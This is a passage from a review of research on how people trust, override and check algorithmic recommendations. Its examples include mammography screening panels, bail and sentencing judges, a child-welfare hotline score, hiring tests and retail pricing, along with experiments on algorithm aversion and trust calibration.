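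|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The panel also took agreement between two radiologists more seriously than agreement between a radiologist and the AI, although agreement with the AI was a far better sign of cancer. Two radiologists may worry about the same harmless feature, whereas a person and an AI are more likely to make different mistakes.

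The figures don't show whether the panel should have recalled more of the women flagged only by the AI. Out of every 1,000 such women, the panel recalled 46 and found ten cancers. If the other 954 had no cancer, the panel chose extremely well and recalling more of them would only have caused needless worry, but if there were twenty cancers among them, it was far too sceptical. Finding out would require following up the women whom the panel sent home. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers feared that radiologists agreed with the AI too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right.

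These panels gave the AI less weight than they gave a colleague, while the groups in the chat room followed the AI more than individuals did. Expertise probably explains some of the difference, since radiologists can judge the image for themselves. A colleague who flagged a mammogram may also be in the room to defend her reasons, which the AI can't do in the same way. But the trial didn't have single radiologists decide the same cases without a panel, so it can't show whether discussion made the decisions better or worse.

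A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 461,818 examinations. In the 260,739 where radiologists had AI support, the software labelled some examinations normal and flagged suspicious ones with a "safety net" alert. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the women recalled were diagnosed with cancer.

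Panels also discussed 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women for further tests, which found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 women recalled. Those 20 women benefited because the panels did not simply accept the AI's label, but the other 1,885 were recalled and did not have cancer. Whether the recalls were worthwhile depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

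The "normal" label seems to have had little influence on which examinations went to the panel. Panels discussed 5.2% of the examinations with that label when radiologists had the AI's support, and 5.1% of those the AI would have labelled normal in the comparison group, where radiologists worked without it. The two groups were not quite alike, because the study found a bias in how radiologists did their reading, but there is no sign in the figures that the label made radiologists careless about raising doubts.

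### Reviewing overrides afterwards

A review held after the decision usually can't change it, unless the office can reopen the file. People who bring their errors to the meeting can still warn other handlers about a fault and tell the developers to fix it.

*Psychological safety* is the belief that one can ask questions and admit mistakes without suffering for it. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites 1999 research by Amy Edmondson as evidence that people who feel this safety are more likely to speak up and report errors. A team that talks openly may therefore report more errors than a silent one, even if it makes no more of them.

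Suppose two offices use the same software and each receives 100 wrong suggestions. Handlers in the open office notice 60 and report 50, while those in the silent office notice 40 and report 10. A manager who compares the reports will think the open office has five times as many problems, although it lets fewer errors through. If she then reprimands its staff, they will learn to report less too.

Psychological safety may not have the same effect on errors made by AI. A handler may find it easier to report the software's mistake than her own. But if she accepted similar suggestions before noticing the fault, reporting it also draws attention to those decisions, and she may fear blame for them as well as for the fault.

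Reich and colleagues' own survey of 2,257 employees at a consulting firm does not settle this, because they asked about using AI, not about reporting its errors. Employees who felt safer were more likely to say they used AI at work. Among those who did, feeling safe did not predict how often or how long they had used it. People who feel safe may be more willing to admit that they use AI, which could explain part of the first result.

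To test later review directly, researchers could randomly assign some teams to regular meetings about AI errors and leave others to work as before. They could not judge the meetings by the number of errors staff reported, because that number should rise if the meetings work but would also rise if the software got worse. They would have to audit a sample of files from both groups, including files where staff accepted the AI's suggestion, since those would not come up in meetings only about overrides.

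## How errors, overrides and disclosure change trust

A claims handler who learns at a review meeting that the software confuses similar names has to decide how much to trust it on her next file. She may stop using it and lose its good suggestions, or keep using it as before and miss its next error. The news may also change what she thinks of the colleague who reported the fault, and of any others who had noticed it and said nothing.

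### Trust that matches what the system can do

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. People tend to rely on a system where they shouldn't when they trust it too much, and to reject help they could use when they trust it too little.

Trust can be right on average and still be of limited use. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong, and 80 of those errors are in the files of the 200 applicants who have worked abroad. A handler who thinks it is right nine times in ten, whatever the file, is well calibrated overall. If a check costs €10, she should check every file under the rule given earlier, for a net gain to the office of €6,000. If she knew where the errors cluster, she would check only those 200 files, for a net gain of €10,800. Lee and See call this matching of trust to particular cases *specificity*.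 People seem capable of it, at least in simulated industrial plants, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

In the reviewed experiments, trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually once the fault is gone. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters as much as its size, and a small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. People who found a system unreliable when they first used it continued to trust it less even after it improved.

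An operator who distrusts an automated system and switches to manual control often can't see how the automation would have performed. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when reliability does.

Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city than among those who didn't. A handler with twenty years' experience might stop using faulty software sooner than a new recruit, even if her judgement is no better than the software's suggestions.

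Sceptics are not necessarily the best overseers of automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances.

### Losing confidence in an algorithm that does better

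*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on trust after errors. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the predictions that counted, some people saw how the model did on 15 students, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

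Everyone then had to choose either the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. On average, they would have earned $1.78 with the model and $1.38 with their own predictions. Later they rated their confidence in both, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| What people had seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
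|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on their confidence in themselves. People who had seen the model's results were also less likely to bet on it, both in this experiment and in the three others that varied what people saw.

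Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The participants had been told that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and then they saw it miss by 23 percentiles on average. But those who also made their own predictions missed by 27. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better, yet they bet on it less often than people who had seen none of its results. Seeing the results made people less willing to bet on the model even in a task about airline traffic, where its errors were only about half as large as their own.

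Vanity explains at most part of this aversion, because seeing the model's results also made participants less likely to choose it over a stranger. These participants did bet on the model more often than others who had to choose between it and themselves, so Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that aversion is stronger among people whose judgement the algorithm might replace.

### What a little control does

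The participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, while a claims handler can usually decide file by file. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested whether that freedom makes people more willing to use an algorithm. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' scores on a maths test, and told them a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it. That rose to 76% when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace ten of the 20 predictions.

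The amount of control hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its predictions by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five, and 68% by up to two. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to improve predictions that miss by 17.5, so people evidently didn't choose the model because they could make it more accurate.

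People also reacted differently to errors when they could adjust the model's predictions. In a further experiment, 818 people made ten predictions using a method the researchers had assigned them, then learned how far off they had been. Those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. Those who could adjust the predictions did not, although their results were, if anything, worse. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's predictions chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to.

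Dietvorst and colleagues present letting people adjust a model's forecasts as a cure for algorithm aversion, and it works when the model is good. In the second round, people who adjusted the forecasts by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who left them alone (18.2). People who adjusted them as much as they liked missed by 20.3, and people who ignored the model missed by 24.5.

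Giving people some control over a model's output would be harmful if the model were bad. People with some control stayed confident in the model after learning of errors that should have lowered their confidence, perhaps because they partly blamed their own adjustments. A right to override, such as the one in the AI Act, might similarly make staff more comfortable with poor software without helping them catch its errors. The comparison is loose, since a handler usually can't choose whether her office uses the software.

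A narrow limit on adjustments would also be a poor rule for a benefit office, because a handler who has found two missing months of employment needs to make a large change. The participants, by contrast, knew nothing that the model didn't, so most of their large adjustments were guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, in which experts' large changes to an algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy and their small ones did not.

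### Trust over repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when people start and stop receiving suggestions, to separate effects that most trials mix together. Suppose that handlers who have never had the software get 80% of files right, those seeing its suggestions for the first time get 88%, and those who have used it for a year get 84%. Comparing only the first and last groups would show a gain of four points. It would not show that the software added eight points at first and that habituation then took away four. If the office then switched the software off and the experienced users got only 75% right, they would also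 have lost five points of their own skill.

*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies that followed people over time. Participants estimated companies' credit ratings in 30 rounds over three sessions. In each round they made a first estimate, saw an AI's advice and could revise. As they learned how accurate they and the AI had been, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied on it more, and their accuracy rose. But they never deferred completely, and most final answers lay between their first estimate and the AI's.

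This is a success on accuracy alone, since people who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors. It may be less desirable in an office that relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes. If a handler's first answers increasingly resemble the software's, she is more likely to make the same mistakes, so writing down her answer before she sees the suggestion becomes a weaker check.

In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), Spatola compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that people relied more over time on assistance designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors in the system's guidance.

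Checking less after a long run of good answers is sensible, so growing reliance alone doesn't show that anyone is at fault. Missing obvious errors is harder to excuse, because noticing them should take little effort. People may miss them because they have stopped looking, or because they have had too little practice at the task to recognise a bad answer. An office could find out which by warning staff that the next ten suggestions include errors. Staff who then found the errors could recognise bad answers and had only stopped looking.

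Practice at doing a task manually seems to help people notice when automation fails. Lee and See describe a flight simulation in which participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. A benefit office could imitate this by hiding the software's suggestion on a few files a week, which would also give it independent decisions to compare with the software's.

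After seeing an AI make errors, people may learn to use it better or come to rely on it too little. In Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, those with the lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the more experienced recruiters. By contrast, Wang and Baiocchi cite two studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to under-rely on it later. Experience may explain the difference. A recruiter who knows the job can work out what kind of CV the AI misjudges and so learn when to ignore it, while a novice may learn only that the AI is sometimes wrong.

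### What colleagues think of people who use AI

People judge both algorithms and the people who use them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 research by Shaffer and others, which found that people think worse of professionals who seek advice from an algorithm than of those who seek it from a human. The evaluators in the Upwork experiment also marked workers down for relying on AI.

Gai, Hou and Tu tested how engineers judge colleagues who use AI, in an experiment described in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*. Engineers at a large technology company reviewed identical code. The researchers told them whether the author was a man or a woman and whether the author had used AI. On average, reviewers rated an author as less competent if they believed the author had used AI. But the penalty fell on women, and Gai says men's ratings stayed the same. Reviewers rated the quality of the code equally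 for men and women.

A reviewer could fairly lower a woman's rating because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a machine may have written it. But that applies equally to men, so it can't explain why only women received lower ratings. Gai says the harshest judges were most often senior men who had not adopted the AI tool themselves.

Engineers also expected the penalty, and those who expected a larger one were less likely to use the tool. A year after its launch, 43% of male engineers and 31% of female engineers had adopted it. Fear of the penalty may not explain the whole gap, since the adoption figures are observational and the experiment measured only how reviewers rated the code.

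Gai advises employers against forcing people to disclose AI use, because those who fear the penalty may avoid the tool or lie. She would rather remove the "AI-generated" label or make it desirable. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, also quoted by HR Reporter, thinks disclosure is important for now. Removing the label would protect women from unfair judgements about their competence, but it would also remove a reason for reviewers to look for the kinds of error that AI tends to make. An employer could keep the label on the code and hide the author's name during the review, although reviewers in a small team would probably guess who wrote it.

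Lee and See distinguish trust based on how well someone or something performs, how they work, and what they intend. Competence falls under the first and openness under the second, so an engineer who admits to using AI might seem less able but more honest. The competence ratings in this experiment don't show how her colleagues would weigh ability against honesty when deciding whether to rely on her.

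The penalty could also discourage people from reporting an AI's errors. Where the tool is optional, an engineer who warns her team that it invents function names also reveals that she uses it. The claims handler doesn't have this worry, because everyone already knows she uses the software. Reporting an error might also repair the engineer's reputation, since it shows that she read the output closely. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which the author says she used AI and lists the mistakes she corrected.

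### When the AI is an "employee"

Some firms now give AI systems a name and a place in the hierarchy. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes research by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on how this affects the people who check the AI's work. Nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union framed AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth put AI agents on the organisation chart.

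BCG gave more than 1,200 finance and human resources professionals the same document, which contained several errors. One group believed a human employee had written it, another an AI tool, and a third a named AI "employee". People in the third group found fewer errors. They also felt less accountable, blamed the AI rather than themselves for a mistake, and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the document.

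An older experiment by Lewandowsky and others, described by Lee and See, may help explain this. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump to a controller, which some knew was automatic and others thought was another person. The two groups based the decision to hand over on different things. One explanation the researchers gave is that people feel finally responsible when they work with a machine, but share responsibility with a colleague. If so, a human name on the software may lead people to treat it as accountable for its work. Matthew Kropp, who led the BCG study, points out that software can't be accountable, since nobody can hire, fire or appraise it.

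Kropp sees the requests for review as a way of passing responsibility, and the work, to somebody else. They could still be worthwhile if the second reader found what the first had missed. But if she also assumed that somebody else was responsible, neither reader would have checked the document carefully.

The "employee" label did not make people more willing to adopt AI either. Those in the "employee" group reported 7% more concern that AI would replace them and 10% less trust in how their workplace would deploy it. That last result is more about trust in the employer than trust in the software.

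BCG advises companies on introducing AI, so it has some interest in finding that they need to manage the process actively. The study's design is still good, because only the label differed between the groups. But a survey in which people read one document can't show whether the effect lasts, and staff who use the "employee" every day may soon treat it like any other program.

### Not knowing what to doubt

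When a colleague makes a mistake, the team can ask her what she was thinking. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, argue that AI errors are harder to deal with because teams can't see how they came about. The result, which they call "trust ambiguity", is that people lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgement, and the team struggles to work out what happened and who is responsible. Seth and Edmondson recommend that leaders admit their own mistakes, encourage experiments and agree in advance on how to handle failures.

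This argument comes from a management magazine article that did not test it. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments fit it only partly, because doubt about the model did not spread to the person. Participants who saw both their own errors and the model's lost confidence in the model, but not consistently in themselves. Those who adjusted the model's predictions, and so shared in its errors, kept their confidence in the method.

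But those participants worked alone and soon learned the right answers. A team that sends out a wrong refusal may not know whether the software misread the record, one handler accepted its suggestion without looking, or another made a bad correction the week before. Seth and Edmondson's argument is more plausible for such a team, and private corrections would strengthen it by removing the evidence that could show which of these happened.

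### Colleagues who never see the errors

When one handler privately corrects the misspelt names, the handler at the next desk sees a record without visible errors and may trust the software too much. Lee and See's review supports this better than it supports the idea that the handler who makes the corrections knows the software is unreliable. Together, the two effects would seem to make trust diverge within the team.

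People base their trust partly on what others tell them. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect. If a rumour can outweigh people's own experience, a flattering record might well mislead a newcomer who has none. Hearing nothing about errors has a weaker effect than a rumour, however, because a handler may think that there are none or may not think about it.

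The handler who makes the repairs doesn't necessarily distrust the software. She knows the fault, can predict it and can work around it, and trust recovers under these conditions in the experiments Lee and See review. People even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. She also has some control over the result, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments such control kept up people's confidence. She may trust the software on most files and watch it closely on names, which would make her trust well calibrated.

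As a result, her colleague at first trusts the software too much and lets errors through. When she finally notices one, she is surprised and doesn't know what caused it or when it will happen again. Lee and See report that unpredictable faults damage trust most, and that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. So private correction could lead the same person to accept wrong suggestions at first and reject right ones later.

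None of the experiments described so far tests this directly. A test could give pairs of handlers the same faulty software and let one of each pair work with it first. In half of the pairs, the second handler would see the first one's corrections, and in the other half, only the finished files. The researchers would then measure how many errors the second handler caught and how much she used the software after finding one. If this argument is right, second handlers who saw only the finished files would miss more errors at the start and reject more correct suggestions after finding their first error.

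## Override records from courts, hospitals, shops and software teams

Few employers run experiments like that one, but many record what their software suggested and what their staff decided. Researchers have used these records to study overrides by judges, child-welfare workers and managers, and a few have run experiments on an organisation's real cases. The people in these records were doing their own jobs, with real defendants, families and job applicants. But because nobody planted the errors, researchers have to work out afterwards which suggestions were wrong. The records also leave out informal ways of getting around a score, such as changing the information that goes into it.

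### Outcomes that nobody sees

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, but they treated release and detention recommendations very differently.

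| The algorithm recommended | Share of cases | Judges overrode | Effect of the override | Does anyone see how the defendant behaves on release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% | He stays in jail | No |
| Detention | 16% | 54% | He goes home | Yes |

A little over half of the overrides therefore kept somebody in jail, and nobody can find out how those defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. A hiring manager has the same problem, since she never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

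Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they can't show how many were jailed needlessly. Suppose 100 defendants share a score, and a judge jails 20 and releases 80, of whom eight get into trouble. If the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones, two of the 20 would have got into trouble, and she jailed 18 people needlessly. But she may have picked those 20 because their files mentioned threats to a witness, which the algorithm ignores. If 15 of them would have got into trouble, she jailed only five people needlessly.

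Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to get into trouble than those released on its advice. That doesn't make their release a mistake, because the algorithm had already rated them as riskier. Judges seem to have chosen with some care among the defendants the algorithm advised against releasing, since those they released had fewer earlier arrests and convictions than those they jailed.

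Workers may also have aims that the software ignores, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the *omitted payoff* problem. A sentencing judge usually considers punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may be a choice to serve those other aims. Bail is simpler, at least in this city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

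### Which judges' overrides helped

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 12% of those they release get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 14%. If the trend continues, a judge who released all low-scoring defendants would see 16% get into trouble. That 16% is an estimate for the whole low-scoring group, including the people most judges would jail.

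The researchers repeated this for groups with different maximum scores, which let them estimate how many people would have got into trouble if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that neither could do better just by being stricter. For example, a judge who released 83% of defendants was compared with an algorithm that released the 83% with the lowest scores.

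On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had picked their overrides at random. The judges released 83% of defendants and the algorithm recommended releasing 84%, so the extra misconduct came mostly from which defendants they released rather than how many.

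The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and at similar levels of risk, so nobody could have identified them from their override rates. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the file, which predict more. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on race and other demographic factors, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

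Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER. The better judges showed no such drop. Public pressure doesn't seem to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

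The usual argument for human overrides is that people know things the software doesn't. These results support that argument for only a small minority of judges. A court could not easily give discretion to only these judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. It could try to teach other judges which facts to look at.

The estimates also assume that a trend continues up to a release rate of 100%, which few judges come close to in every group. It is less likely that the weaker judges cared about a different kind of misconduct, since the results were similar when missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests were measured separately. But the judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. Judges who learn more about each defendant might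 make better overrides, or they might react to more irrelevant details.

### One judge with and without the score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores risk from a defendant's age and criminal history. The same judge decided the other half without it.

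The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in roughly three cases in ten, including cases where the judge never saw the recommendation but the researchers could calculate it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. An ordinary log has no cases without a suggestion, so all of this agreement would look like deference.

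Randomisation also solves much of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 600 people who then stay out of trouble in the half without the tool and 630 in the half with it. Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. But chance alone divided the defendants, so the two halves should contain about the same number of harmless people. The tool must therefore have spared about 30 harmless people from bail, whatever the total is.

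In the actual trial, the judge made about as many wrong decisions with the tool as without it, counting both needless bail and releases that led to a new arrest. There was also no sign that seeing the tool's recommendations made the judge better at choosing which ones to reject.

The tool decided no cases alone in the trial, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Even at best, it would have needlessly required bail from more people than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is preferable to the tool alone if needlessly requiring bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

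This does not necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge, and the researchers counted that against it by testing it with its own cut-off. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparison. The Wisconsin tool might rank defendants quite well but have a cut-off that is too low. The judge might also have been among the best 10% in the other city.

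The Wisconsin results are interim and cover around 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers also assumed that the recommendations in some cases did not affect the judge's decisions in others. They used only first arrests to make this more credible, but a judge who learned from the tool which facts matter could still have used that knowledge in the cases without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

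### Sentencing judges with other aims

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using a risk score to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Judges kept the final say, and they diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*).

The score still influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who should have been almost alike. Those who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A recommendation can therefore change many decisions even when judges override it more than half the time.

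Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of the whole risk-score policy by comparing offenders it covered with offenders it did not, before and after it began. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, while total incarceration stayed about the same. This should have reduced reoffending if the scores gave judges new information about risk, but the study found no robust evidence of a reduction. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

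Judges' leniency toward young offenders partly explains this. Young offenders are more likely to commit another crime, so they got high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. The policy raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

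If sentencing is meant only to prevent crime, these overrides probably did some harm, because Stevenson and Doleac estimate that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. If sentencing should also reflect blame, the judges were considering something important that the score left out. Judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to defend. This was part of the reason racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

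Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every diversion recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. But the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges tended to imprison the people with that score who were most likely to reoffend, following every recommendation would have led to more crime than the simulation estimated.

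The state introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, but sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest one possible explanation, that a low score protected lenient judges from political attack if the offender committed another crime.

Bail decisions provide some support for this idea. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If so, some of the agreement in court logs comes from judges who already wanted to be lenient.

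### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best evidence that staff can make up for a system's errors. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20. The software also labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory to investigate, but workers could choose not to investigate them if a supervisor approved.

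Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because a database query returned zeros instead of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and analysed 11,802 reports. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

The difference is modest, and staff still investigated 57% of the reports with a mistaken label. Not all of those investigations were errors, because the caller may have described something alarming that the score doesn't take into account.

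Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. The table shows reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Staff investigated | Investigated families whom the county accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | Around 30% | 15% |

If staff had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated the same share in both rows. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label whatever score the software displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

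The researchers used the last column to check whether these were good decisions. After an investigation begins, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. The high acceptance rate in the top row suggests that hotline staff had picked out families in real need. But the social worker's decision is also a judgement, perhaps based on some of the same records, and nobody visited the families the staff screened out. So the check can show that many investigations were worthwhile, but not how many children in danger the hotline missed.

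De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the county's own records. The fault had corrupted the score's inputs but not those records, so a worker who looked up a family's history would see the correct information.

The hotline staff had also learned to do the job before the score existed. New recruits who have always worked with the score may be worse at noticing when it makes no sense. This is worth testing, because an office that measures its staff's skill in the first year of a new system might overestimate how well later recruits will oversee it.

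There is no sign that the staff worked out what was wrong with the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. Staff can evidently correct many cases without discovering the fault behind them. An office could look for such faults by checking whether overrides cluster in files with something in common, but only if staff record their overrides.

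The staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and they noticed the high ones mainly at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern in how Maryland judges responded to human errors in sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders. An average rate of caught errors can therefore hide that staff miss nearly all the errors in one direction.

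### Managers who overrule a test or a price

Firms have also had disappointing results from overrides, at least in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test sorting applicants for low-skilled service jobs into three groups. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone from a lower group while an applicant from a higher group went unhired (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*).

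Using the hiring test increased the average time new employees stayed in the job by about 15%. Managers often made exceptions to its recommendations, though some made many more than others. Those who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average than managers who faced similar applicants and made fewer. If they had mostly used their discretion to spot good people whom the test underrated, their hires should have been better.

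The researchers never see how the rejected applicants would have done, but they can still compare managers with one another. The result therefore applies to managers who override often, but not to each individual exception. Some exceptions may not be overrides, since the top-scoring applicant might have taken another job before the manager could hire her. Managers with many exceptions might also run less pleasant workplaces, which people leave sooner regardless of who hired them. The researchers reduced this problem by accounting for differences between locations. Hoffman and colleagues kept the same conclusion when they published the paper in 2018.

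Shops can measure the value of overrides more directly than courts can, because they can experiment with their own decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha ran such an experiment at a car parts retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms price most products but managers monitor them and can intervene.

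An experiment like this should run long enough to include the software's rare, large errors. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that algorithms tracking competitors' prices once put a textbook on sale for $23 million. Another error priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose managers' overrides cost a shop £1,000 a month, but once every five years a manager prevents a loss of £100,000. The overrides save the shop a net £40,000 over the five years, yet a three-month trial would probably show only a loss of £3,000. The shop might do better still if it let managers override only extreme prices.

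In ordinary months, however, managers' resistance can cost money. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers setting retail prices did not always follow the recommendations that would have brought in the most revenue, because they did not trust the tool. Qi and Wang cite research by Sun and colleagues on warehouses, and by others on restocking and ride-hailing, in which workers reduced an algorithm's benefits by departing from its instructions.

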